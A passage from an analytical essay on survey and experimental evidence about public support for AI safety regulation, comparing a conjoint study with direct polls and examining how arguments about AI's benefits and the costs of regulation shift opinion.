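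Higher income and education were also associated with stronger agreement that AI requires regulation, in an analysis that did adjust for country. Wealthier, more educated people may therefore be more willing to regulate AI but less inclined to put safety first. They would then appear to be the strongest supporters in a poll on "AI regulation" but the weakest in a poll on safety versus innovation.

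Left-right ideology made no difference to the preference for safety. The researchers measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership of business, and whether governments or individuals should provide for people. These questions don't measure party loyalty, so they would not detect whether American Republicans are less supportive of safety rules because of what their leaders say about AI. Knowledge made little difference either. About 3,300 respondents correctly identified an AI application, an AI company and a feared consequence of AI, and their preference for safety was similar to everyone else's.

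### Why the preference looks smaller than in direct polls

The American figure of 65% is 15 points below Gallup's 80%. But Gallup let people say they were unsure, and this experiment did not. Among Americans who took a side in Gallup's poll, 90% chose the rules, so the true gap is about 25 points.

The innovation option was much more attractive here than in Gallup's survey. Gallup's respondents could have speed only by accepting weaker rules, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg offered regulation that would strengthen innovation. It's unclear what such regulation would do, but it might fund research, simplify permits or set technical standards, and a person could want any of these without wanting companies to release untested models.

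The other features also influenced people's choices. Someone who values safety but distrusts the government may choose innovation rules written by technology firms over safety rules written by the government. There could be many such people even though the average gap between government and firms is small, because people with equally strong feelings in the opposite direction would cancel them out. Gallup's respondents didn't have to weigh other features when they chose.

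Careless answers also explain part of the difference. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, though it was a demanding one that told them to ignore the question they appeared to be answering. People also chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time. The preference for safety was only slightly stronger among those who passed the check, but attentive people make mistakes too. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies with new American respondents and gave each person one of the tasks twice, a few moments apart. Depending on the study, people made the same choice only 73% to 81% of the time. In a separate survey by the same team, answers to ordinary questions matched 87% to 97% of the time, even after a week.

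These mistakes push results towards 50%, because when most people prefer safety, more of them can slip from safety to innovation than the other way around. If r is the share of repeated tasks that get the same answer, the correction is

corrected share = 0.5 + (observed share − 0.5) / √(2r − 1).

Lundgren and Tallberg didn't repeat any tasks, so r is unknown. At 75%, a typical value in Clayton and colleagues' studies, the American figure would become

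0.5 + (0.647 − 0.5) / √0.5 ≈ 0.71, or 71%.

That would remove about 6 of the 15 points. To reach 80%, r would have to be about 62%, far lower than in any of the eight studies. So measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the difference from Gallup's result, and the more appealing alternative probably explains much of the rest.

Direct questions don't always produce 80% either. YouGov asked people in seven European Union countries, including Germany, whether effective regulation or encouraging AI development was more important, and between 55% and 73% chose regulation, depending on the country. Germans favored safety in 68% of their choices in the conjoint experiment, which is within that range, so a conjoint experiment need not give a much lower figure than a direct question. The result depends at least as much on the alternatives people are offered as on the type of question.

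### What the proposals leave out

Mode is the closest of the three features to the question of a mandate, since the survey's introduction described its two versions as public regulation and "private self-regulation". Americans were almost indifferent between them, choosing the government's proposal only about 52% of the time when the mode differed. This seems to conflict with the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, in which likely voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by a wide margin.

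However, Lundgren and Tallberg varied who would develop the regulation, while the institute varied whether companies could refuse a review that the government would conduct in either case. Someone may want engineers at technology firms to write the safety standards and also want the law to enforce them. Gallup's respondents were similarly divided about who should write the rules. The near-tie in the conjoint experiment is therefore weak evidence against a mandate, but it suggests that Americans care more about the rules' purpose than about who drafts them.

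No proposal mentioned testing. The term "AI harms" was also broad, and the introductions encouraged respondents to think of different harms in each area, including lost jobs and invasions of privacy. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release would do little to prevent either. A respondent who chose safety because she feared for her job might have no opinion on such tests.

The safety proposals also didn't specify whether innovation would slow down, by how much, or who would pay. Respondents had to assume a conflict between the two goals, and many probably didn't, since they rated both kinds of proposal favorably. So the 12.5-point gap measures which goal people prefer, not how much support for safety falls when they're told about such drawbacks. To measure that, the researchers could have added a fourth feature that specified a delay of zero, one or six months. A fifth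 could have varied whether China adopts the same rules.

The survey also predates the AI security breaches of summer 2026. If preferences depend on how risky AI seems, as Lundgren and Tallberg argue, the gap may have grown since.

### Arguments about benefits and arguments about costs

Other researchers have tested how hearing an argument for AI, or an argument against regulating it, affects people's opinions. The two kinds of argument seem to have different effects.

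In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans were randomly assigned to read a mock news article on AI's benefits, a matching article on its risks, or, as a control, a short definition of AI. Each article was a little over 400 words long. The benefits article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale but did not reduce the importance people attached to federal regulation. The risks article lowered support for development by 0.67 points and raised the importance they attached to regulation by 0.21 points.

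Reading about better medical diagnoses and personalized teaching made people like AI more without making them want less regulation. That is a problem for opponents of a testing mandate who argue only from AI's potential benefits. The experiment also supports Lundgren and Tallberg's view that perceived risk affects what people want from the government, because the researchers randomly chose who read about the risks. But they excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The remaining readers may have been more patient than the control group, which slightly weakens the comparison. Each article also covered several subjects, so the results don't show which benefit or risk mattered.

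Shorter messages can affect attitudes to AI too. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment, found that Americans who saw AI described as social progress supported it more than those who saw it described as a Pandora's box. Adding pictures of friendly assistants or menacing film robots made no difference. The questions were about developing, funding and banning AI, so the results don't show whether either description changed support for safety rules.

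The benefits article did not weaken support for regulation, but the environmental messages that Brodeur, Cook and Valenta tested did. Perhaps a specific benefit that regulation might delay is more persuasive than a general list of benefits. The two experiments also used different questions and samples, which could explain the difference just as well.

Arguments about the costs of regulation seem more effective. Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, surveyed large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from April to August 2024. They compared arguments about AI's risks, the costs of regulating it, and ways to control AI without the government. The areas included security, data privacy, misinformation, discrimination and worker replacement. In most areas, the argument about costs reduced support for regulation the most.

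This is the most direct multi-country evidence that telling people what AI regulation would cost reduces their support for it. It is compatible with the preference for safety in the conjoint experiment, because respondents there never had to consider the cost of a particular rule.

Gallego and Kuo conclude that drawing attention to key costs can reduce citizens' concern about AI. Their conference abstract doesn't specify the costs or the size of the drop, and both matter for a testing mandate. Their conclusion would fit a fall in support for a mandate from 80% to 75%, which would leave it very popular, or to 45%, which would leave it without a majority.
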